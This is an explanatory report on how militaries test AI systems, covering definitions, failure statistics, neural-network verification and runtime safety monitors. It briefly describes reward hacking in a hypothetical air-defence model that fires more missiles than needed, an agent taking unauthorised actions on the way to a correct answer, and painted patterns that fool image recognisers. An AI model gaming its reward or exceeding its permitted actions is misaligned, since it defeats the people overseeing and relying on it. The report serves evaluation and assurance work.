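# Testing whether military AI is secure, reliable and controllable

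## What militaries ask of AI, and what the words mean

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once required human perception or judgement. It finds vehicles in drone footage, helps drones navigate, merges reports from many sensors into one map, and proposes targets. Some of it runs inside weapons and some on computers in headquarters. A mistake can kill the wrong people, and a breakdown can leave soldiers without a tool their plans depend on. So before governments give this software to their forces, they want evidence that it works, that an enemy cannot corrupt it and that people can stop it.

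The United States and China, though rivals, describe this goal in nearly the same words. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed in June, requires American national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" by design. China had told the United Nations in April 2025, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), that military AI should stay "secure, reliable, and controllable".

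The match is looser than it looks. China left its three words undefined, and later in the same paper the trio comes back with "safety" where "secure" had stood (Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both). The White House did define its four:

- Reliability is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is its ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and these include circumstances "outside intended operating conditions".
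- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it will "pursue a given set of objectives".
- Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed".

The White House treated "AI security" separately from these four properties. It means protecting the whole "technology stack", from the chips and data pipelines to the finished application, to preserve the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. In plain terms, nobody steals or tampers with the model or its data, and the system runs when people need it. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of commentaries by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, presents the four properties as depending on security. That seems right, because an enemy who can secretly alter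 a model's training data can undo all four at once.

This definition ties reliability to "given conditions", so anyone who calls a system reliable needs to say which conditions they mean. Much of the difficulty in testing military AI begins with specifying those conditions.

Older definitions are still in use within the same government. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for the final round of testing before a system enters service, defines "reliable" AI as having well-defined uses, undergoing safety and security testing, giving consistent outputs and recovering from errors. This definition combines reliability, robustness and security. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets a stricter standard for "robustness" than the White House does, because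 a robust system must avoid unacceptably poor performance whatever the inputs or the mission. A system that maintains "a level of performance" in bad weather could meet the White House's standard and still fail the guidebook's because of one rare and disastrous error.

### How the properties come apart

A system can have one of these properties and lack another, so a commander would learn little from a single score for "trustworthiness".

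Suppose image-recognition software correctly labels 99 in 100 ordinary photographs of vehicles. Then an enemy paints a pattern on the roof of a missile launcher, and the software labels the launcher a bus. The software is reliable under the conditions of the first test but easy to deceive, and testing it on more ordinary photographs would not have revealed that.

A drone that finds and strikes its targets well but that nobody can recall after launch is reliable but uncontrollable. Engineers may even have made it uncontrollable while making it robust. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, identifies the radio link as the main weakness of today's drones. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course. A drone that can finish its mission without the link no longer has that weakness.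 But an operator needs the same link to call off the strike, so the drone also needs some other way to stop.

Conversely, a system can be controllable but unreliable. One example is software that proposes targets, waits for a person to approve each one, and lets anyone switch it off at any moment, but gets a third of its proposals wrong. The off switch helps only if someone notices the errors.

Steerability fails in a less obvious way. Some models learn by trial and error from a reward, a numerical score for each attempt. The Department of Defense warns testers in its AI guidebook about "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward and learns behaviour that scores well in training but is useless in operations. An air-defence model rewarded for each missile it fires at a hostile aircraft might learn to fire three, very reliably, where one would do.

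In American debates, "control" has come to include control over the supplier. The White House also wants a guarantee that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz trace that demand to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contractual limits on the use of its model. A system could meet this requirement and still ignore its operator's order to stop.

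### Testing and the operating envelope

Test and evaluation is the standard name for finding out which of these properties a system has. Testers gather data on how it behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge the data against stated criteria. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Department of the Air Force has traditionally divided this work into two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, people like those who will use the system try to carry out a mission with it, in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. An aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

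Both stages rely on an operating envelope, which is the stated range of conditions that the makers intend a system for and that testers have tried it in. For an aircraft, the envelope might be a range of altitudes and speeds and a list of permissible weather. For an image recogniser, it would have to cover at least the camera, height, season, light and kinds of vehicle on the ground. Test results don't guarantee how a system will behave outside its envelope.

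### Four kinds of system

AI and autonomy are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses "autonomy" to mean delegating a task to a machine, and treats AI as one means of getting the task done. A landmine, for example, acts without an operator but contains no AI, while an image recogniser can be very advanced AI and only label pictures. Testers have to measure different things depending on what the software does and who acts on its output.

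An image recogniser is the simplest case. It learns from pictures that people have labelled, and a tester can check its answers against the truth. Suppose a set of photographs contains 100 tanks, and the software correctly marks 90 of them but also marks 30 lorries as tanks. Its recall (the share of real tanks it found) is 90%. Its precision (the share of the objects it marked as tanks that really were tanks) is 90 out of 120, or 75%. A gunner facing the tanks will care most about recall, while a lawyer worried about the lorry drivers will care most about precision. The Department of Defense's manual requires a test set that shares no items with the training data and that the developers never see, since a model can do well on familiar pictures and badly on new ones. Such tests are fairly cheap, but they cover only the component and don't show what happens when it is mounted on a shaking aircraft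 and connected to a weapon.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Testers have to try an autonomous weapon's sensors, navigation, aiming and means of breaking off an attack together, outdoors, against people trying to jam and fool them. The Department of Defense points out in its autonomy guidebook that when no human is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. People still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one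 can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to CSIS, no military has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Russia's V2U has come closest, and narrower functions such as automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine.

A decision-support system recommends, ranks or summarises while a person makes the formal decision. Examples include Ukraine's Delta, which combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors with reports citizens send by chatbot, and the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. Testers have to study the person and the software together. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, an attentive officer who catches eight lets two through, while a tired officer who catches one lets nine through using the same software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's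 output when one should question it, can therefore matter more than another percentage point of accuracy.

How strict these tests should be depends partly on whether such software counts as a weapon. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook does not cover software that helps people make decisions but takes no physical action. CSIS argues that a definition of autonomous weapons should include any software that can select and engage targets by commanding other machines, because the software makes the lethal choice and the drone only carries it out. This argument is strong for software that commands the strike. It is weaker where an officer makes a real choice each time, but whether the officer does so also needs testing.

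An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory, without instructions for each step. From one request, it might search databases, write code, query a sensor and draft an order. Each step builds on earlier ones, so small error rates compound. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, and nothing catches mistakes, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. A system can also reach a correct final answer after taking an unauthorised action along the way, so a tester needs a record of everything it did and needs to know what it was allowed to do.

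These systems usually build on generative models, which produce text, images or code. People use such models for tasks that their developers never trained them for, so a tester has to find out which tasks a model can do and how well it does them. In February 2025 the Department of Defense called the testing of generative AI "still in its infancy". Two months earlier, it had excluded generative AI and models that learn by reward from its operational testing manual until procedures for testing them mature.

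Real products mix the four kinds. A targeting platform may contain a dozen recognisers, a ranking program and an agent that writes the summary. Each part may pass its own test while the combination fails.

### Why learned software is hard to test

In ordinary software, a programmer wrote every rule, and a tester can check the program against a document that specifies what it should do. The Department of Defense puts older, rule-based AI in the same class and calls it "just software". In machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples and correct its mistakes until it develops its own procedure. The model stores this procedure in parameters, which are numbers. Some image models have hundreds of millions of them, and some language models have billions. Individual parameters generally have no plain meaning, so testers cannot read them as they read code. Training also involves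 chance, so the same data can produce a different model on a second run.

The underlying problem is the lack of a full specification. Nobody can write down, for every pixel, what makes a picture a picture of a tank, and machine learning would be unnecessary if somebody could. The training examples stand in for the specification, but they have gaps that nobody has listed, and written requirements do not fill them. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook says that testers regularly face requirements that are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. For example, a tester given the requirement "shall identify hostile vehicles in all weather" cannot tell when to stop testing.

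Learned software also breaks the assumption in ordinary test plans that behaviour changes smoothly between tested points. A test team cannot fly an aircraft at every speed, so it measures at some speeds and estimates the rest. This works because an aircraft's behaviour mostly does change smoothly, and physics predicts where the exceptions lie, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, the Department of Defense explains in the AI guidebook, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, and bad results may be scattered through the middle of the operating range instead of gathered at its edges. Testing selected points and interpolating will then make the system look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and looking for the worst case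 by red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to make the system fail. Testers may still find it hard to repeat a failure, because they may be unable to recreate the exact input.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can happen when a recogniser trained on summer photographs is used in snow, or when a camera is replaced or its lens gets scratched. The National Academies call it a certainty that fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Civilian systems face this too, but a military system has an opponent with good reason to cause the shift on purpose, by repainting vehicles or building decoys.

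Developers correct for distribution shift by retraining the model, but the retrained model then has to be tested again. In the Air Force's traditional sequence, a system passed its tests, went into service, and after some years reached full operational capability, at which point development and testing were complete. A learned system has no such point, because each retraining produces a model with new parameters, which may fix a failure in snow and introduce one in fog. If a test campaign takes six months and the developer updates the model every month, the final report describes software that is no longer in use. Testers can rerun old tests on the new version, and much of that work can be automated. But the National Academies note that retraining on field data requires equipment to record the data and a link to send it home, and units near the front often lack the bandwidth.

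Testing is still useful, but a good test result for learned software applies to fewer situations and goes out of date sooner than the same result for a radio or a rifle.

### Assurance

Militaries test AI systems to gain what they call assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the Pentagon's AI office, defines it as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope, "without introducing unacceptable risks". The paper accepts some risk, because no system can be free of it, but requires the confidence to last through the system's whole life. A fielded system can therefore lose its assurance when the model or its surroundings change. An assurance case is the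 written argument that connects the claims about a system to the evidence.

Kapusta and colleagues also describe how a system can pass every review and still be dangerous. A security team tries the usual attacks on a robot's software and finds nothing. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a printed patch in front of the camera could make the robot swerve, because the security team thinks of cameras as hardware and the board assumes attacks are another team's responsibility.

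The evidence that might close such gaps comes from statistical theory, mathematical proof, laboratory tests of models, deliberate attacks, simulations, experiments with operators, field trials, combat records and outside audits.

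## How much reliability a test can prove

Statistical theory gives the number of trials needed to support a claim about reliability. Suppose the makers of a target recogniser say that it fails less than 1% of the time, and it passes 100 trials in a row. That proves little, because a recogniser that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass all 100 trials more than a third of the time.

To find out how many trials would be enough, let p be the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out. A system that fails at this rate gets one trial right with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants this chance of a lucky pass to be small, say 5%. In general it is 1 − C, where C is the confidence the tester is after. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

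n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is just over 298. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a good estimate of the number of trials needed.

A test that allows one failure can support the same claim, but it needs about 58% more trials than a test that allows none. The chance of a lucky pass is then the chance of at most one failure, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1), and the extra trials bring that down to 5%.

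| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The tester has to decide before starting how many failures to allow. Suppose a team plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473, hoping for no more. A system with a 1% failure rate now has two chances to pass, so it will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

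"95% confidence" describes how reliably the test screens out bad systems, not the chance that a system that passes is good. If a defence ministry put 100 systems that each fail 1% of the time through the 299-trial test, about five would pass. The test also rejects many good systems. One that fails only 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the allowed rate, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

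Whether it is practical to run this many trials depends on what each trial involves. A recogniser can process 30,000 photographs quickly, although people have to label them first. No one will fire 30,000 missiles to test a guidance program, and even 299 would be a lot.

### Failures too rare to test for

For some jobs, a failure rate of 0.01% is far too high. At that rate, an air-defence system that classifies 1,000 airliners a day near a busy air route would mistake one for an attacker about once every ten days. To show with 95% confidence that this happens no more than once in ten years, testers would need about 11 million trials without a mistake.

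*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a typical requirement for computers that lives depend on: at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

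Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make it practical to prove very high reliability. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves the ones that rarely show up. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging record of a real program and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times the estimate at that point.

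Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing is 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor would first have to watch it run that long without failing.

These results do not rule out AI for most military work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy also introduces more faults. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) expects users to compare an AI system with whatever they had before it. If human analysts miss 5% of the vehicles in drone footage, a few hundred good trials can show that software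 misses fewer. But for systems whose rare failures are catastrophic, the 1993 results mean that a test record alone will never be enough.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show that driverless cars are no worse on those measures.

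In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) says Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure concerns what a developer can show before anyone allows mass use. Strigini was continuing an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, in which the software researcher Derek Jones had called the figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Counting accidents across a huge fleet answers the question only after mass use has begun. Armies that field drones by the thousand can collect data in the same way, but only once soldiers and civilians are exposed to the failures.

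### Evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule uses only the trial results. That seems wasteful, since a developer normally also has design reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can use such evidence. The assessor states a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it as results arrive.

A full prior requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. If the assessor fills the gaps with a convenient curve, its shape may determine the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

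An assessor might be 90% sure before the test that the target recogniser fails at most 0.01% of the time, and want to be 95% sure that it fails no more than 1% of the time. In the worst case, a good recogniser fails exactly 0.01% of the time and a bad one just over 1%, the rate at which a bad one is hardest to detect. Each trial without a failure then multiplies the odds that the recogniser is good by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 76 such trials instead of 299. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 296, and one who starts at 10% needs 517.

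Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles of driving without a death to claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

This does reduce the number of trials needed, but mostly because of the confidence the assessor assumes at the start. In the recogniser example, the 76 trials only raise that confidence from 90% to 95%, so the argument depends on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that engineers can check by conventional means. Without such a backup, there is much less justification for a strong prior. A developer's good reputation adds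 little. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded five times out of five, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is 6 in 7. Even that assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and they found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

A strong prior also increases the amount of testing needed after a failure. Suppose one person dies during the road tests and the developer wants to claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion miles. An assessor using the conservative method, with its 90% prior, would need 3.9 billion. The prior allows for the possibility that a good car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

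Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a conservative Bayesian assessment is conservative only for a particular claim. The least favourable prior for "the failure rate is below 1%" may be too optimistic for "the next 500 missions will succeed", so an assessor who changes the claim has to redo the calculation.

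The Pentagon is interested in this approach. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes research for its operational test office on Bayesian ways to combine results from contractors' tests, developmental tests, live fire, simulations and operational tests, so that weapons reach the forces sooner. Combining results would avoid many expensive trials, provided a system's performance in a contractor's test is a good guide to its performance in combat.

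### The assumptions in war

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose a recogniser fails 0.1% of the time by day and 9.1% at night, and testers run nine-tenths of their trials by day. They will measure a failure rate of 1%. If the enemy then starts moving only at night, the same software will fail 9.1% of the time.

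Testers can estimate a separate failure rate for each situation, as *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing safety-related machine learning, does. This gives a truer picture than a single overall rate but takes more trials. Five kinds of weather, four times of day and six types of vehicle make 120 combinations. Ruling out a 1% failure rate in each one takes 35,880 trials without a failure, and that covers only the ones somebody thought of. Listing the combinations is harder for military systems than for cars, because testers can list the roads a car will use but don't know where the next war will be or what the enemy will use.

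The assumption that trials are independent is just as doubtful. A drone that films one tank for two minutes at 25 frames a second produces 3,000 pictures, but they share the same tank, camera and light. A recogniser that gets the first one right will probably get nearly all of them right, so the test is closer to one trial than to the 3,000 independent ones that would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

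Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor slightly doubts that test results are independent. They assigned a 5% chance to the possibility that successes and failures come in clusters, and made the most pessimistic assumptions about it. As failure-free trials accumulated, confidence in the system rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. This makes some sense, because a very long perfect record can mean that the system is excellent, but also that all the tests were easy or that the program scoring them was missing the failures. The fall depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so it is a reason to check the tests rather than to stop testing.

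The records may leave out too much detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a driverless car's safety monitor. Its log records when the monitor failed, but not whether it stepped in needlessly or missed a danger. They found that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they try to use it cautiously. A military log has the same defect if it marks both missed tanks and misidentified lorries as "wrong".

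The count of failure-free trials also applies to only one version of the system. Under the zero-failure rule, a new version starts again from zero, because the formula does not connect its failure rate to the old version's. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, because a programmer who removes a small fault may introduce a large one. Retraining a model carries the same risk. A developer who updates a model monthly and wants to rule out a 0.1% failure rate each time needs about 100 fresh trials a day. Rerunning the old trials can catch new faults in familiar cases, but those trials are no longer a random sample once the developer has tuned the model to pass them.

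An assessor with good reason to think the new version is no worse than the old one can keep some of the old evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much for a car that had already driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no more miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. It can need more because the old version's assessment started from a strong prior about its safety, and the new version's relies on an uncertain comparison with the old. The same calculation applies to a car that moves to a new city, and presumably to a drone that moves to a new front.

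The assumption that fails worst in war is that nobody is choosing the inputs. Suppose the painted pattern that made a recogniser label a missile launcher a bus always fools the recogniser, but turns up by chance on only one vehicle in 100,000. A test on 29,956 random photographs would miss the pattern about three times in four, and the recogniser would then be certified to a failure rate below 0.01%, which is correct for random vehicles. But an enemy who discovers the pattern will paint it on every launcher, and the failure rate against launchers will be close to 100%.

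### Systems that work in many steps

Agentic systems need much more reliable components than single-step systems do, because the chance of finishing a task is the product of the chances of getting each step right. The agent in the earlier example gets each step right 99% of the time, so it finishes only about 60% of its 50-step tasks (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6) and would finish about 37% of 100-step tasks. Butler and Finelli used the same arithmetic for a program that takes ten inputs a second. To have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, the program can fail on no more than about three inputs in a thousand trillion.

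To complete 95% of its 50-step tasks, an agent must fail on no more than about 0.1% of steps. Testers could try to establish that rate with about 2,900 single-step trials without a failure. Running 59 whole tasks without a failure takes almost the same amount of work (2,950 steps) and directly rules out a 5% task failure rate. Whole tasks are the better choice because testers don't have to assume that errors at different steps are independent.

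That assumption makes a big difference. If each step is right 99% of the time, the success rate for the whole task can range from 50%, if no task contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few hard tasks. So the 60% figure is a reasonable first guess when a tester knows only the error rate per step.

Correcting errors can raise the success rate more than a better model would. If the agent, or something checking it, catches and corrects half of the errors, the success rate over 50 steps rises from 60% to 78%. If it corrects nine in ten, the rate is 95%. But the checker has to notice the error, and a second AI model may have the same weaknesses as the first. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their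 failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Two recognisers trained on similar photographs will probably also tend to fail on the same inputs.

The correction also has to come in time. An agent can rewrite a database query after it returns nonsense, but if step 50 launches a missile, something has to catch any errors in the first 49 steps before the launch.

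## Mathematical proof and automatic safety limits

A test tries a sample of inputs, and an enemy can look for one that the sample missed. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated region at once, so it holds no matter who chooses the input. Engineers call this formal verification. For a neural network, the kind of learned model behind most image recognisers, the property to prove usually has this form:

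for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y.

Here f is the network. X might be the set of all positions of another aircraft close ahead, and Y the set of all outputs that command our aircraft to turn. People can prove such a statement without understanding the network's parameters, but they have to write down X and Y.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a tiny network keeps a drone on course. Its input x, between −1 and 1, is how far the drone has drifted to the left or right, and its output is the strength of the correction. Engineers want to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.5. The network has two internal nodes:

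a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

output = a + b

Each node applies a ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Many real networks contain thousands or millions of ReLUs.

Interval arithmetic feeds ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. That isn't good enough, because 2 is more than 1.5. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the connection between a and b, which can't both be 1 since x can't be positive and negative at once.

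The engineers can solve this by splitting the problem into two cases. When x is between −1 and 0, a is exactly 0 and b is between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, b is exactly 0 and a is between 0 and 1, so the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, which proves that the output never exceeds 1.

If they had asked for a limit of 0.8, no amount of splitting would have proved it, because an input of 0.9 gives an output of 0.9. An input like this is a counterexample, which shows the engineers what to fix. The computer may also run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

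### Networks that keep aircraft apart

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It uses the speeds and positions of two aircraft to choose one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early version looked up the answer in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft computers. Developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. But the networks also give advice for situations between the table's entries, and even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out bad advice there.

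*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that could prove that a neural network has a given property. The program searches for an input that would break the property, and if it shows that none exists, the property is proved. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. At first it lets the ReLUs take inconsistent values, then repairs them one at a time, and it splits a ReLU into two cases only if repairs keep failing. Most of the 300 ReLUs in each network never needed splitting. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 internal nodes.

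| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If it is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
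| If it is far above or below and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Thirty-five networks violated another requirement, but the requirement itself was wrong. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" last, and the developers decided that this was acceptable.

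Provers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest for them. The contest included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Three programs each answered all 186, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

### What provers can handle now

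The winner of the 2026 contest settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best prover settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The same prover settled only 125 of 200 questions about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have internal operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The comparison is a little unfair because the people who set the transformer questions had removed the easy ones. Still, the design of a network and the size of the region X can matter more than the number of parameters.

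Most of the image questions concern robustness to small changes. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ that satisfies

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ,

which means that no single number in the input changes by more than δ. In a photograph whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, a radius of 2/255 lets every value move by two steps, which a person would hardly notice. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and for which a prover has shown that no change within the radius would alter the label.

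Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that their developers had trained specially to make such proofs possible. One network, which sorts tiny pictures into ten kinds of object, labels 84% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66% at two steps. The gap is partly due to the prover running out of time on 7% of the pictures. A network trained to withstand changes of eight steps labels only 57% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35%. The developers therefore gave up a lot of ordinary accuracy for the wider guarantee, and a military buyer would have to decide whether that was worthwhile.

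These guarantees cover much less than they seem to. The pattern painted on the missile launcher in the earlier example changes a patch of pixels by far more than eight steps, so the certificate doesn't apply to it. Researchers can choose more realistic regions, such as all the pictures a camera would take as it moves slightly. In 2026, provers produced 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples on 100 such cases, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Each certificate is also tied to one picture, so the 66% is an ordinary test result about how often a guarantee is available. It may be lower for pictures from a snowy front than for the test set.

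Work on language models has barely begun. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether tiny changes to the numerical input of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, could alter the next word it predicts. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified that the prediction would stay the same in 20 of 50 samples. These certificates are not quite proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen after a factor of 1.5 had produced some false certificates.

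### When a proof is wrong or beside the point

Provers have bugs. The 2025 contest included 50 properties that researchers had deliberately made false, with counterexamples hidden where the usual searches would miss them. One prover reported 12 of the 50 as proved, and another reported 18. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed prover, and one answer from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

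Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof made on an office server might therefore not quite hold on a drone's chip. Engineers can leave a margin for these differences. The contest's organisers also want provers to eventually write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

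A correct proof may also cover too little. Proving that a network always advises a right turn does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how they move and what the network advises next. Katz and colleagues left that step for later work. A sister contest deals with networks together with the machines they control, and Sasaki describes it in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* as complementary to the main one. The main contest now has some questions of this kind. One set asks whether a controller keeps a simplified, two-dimensional quadcopter stable, and the two best provers settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But that model has only 275 parameters, and another small network stands in for the physics of flight. The proofs apply to a real quadcopter only as far as it behaves like that network.

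### Runtime assurance

Nobody can yet prove that a large network will fly an aircraft safely, but engineers can often do without that proof. In runtime assurance, a simple program watches the complex one and takes over before it can break a safety limit. The arrangement has four parts:

- The complex controller flies the aircraft. It may be a neural network that nobody fully understands.
- The monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed many times a second and works out how close it is to the limit.
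- The fallback is a simple manoeuvre that leads to safety, such as levelling off or climbing.
- The switching rule determines when the fallback takes over, and when the complex controller gets the aircraft back.

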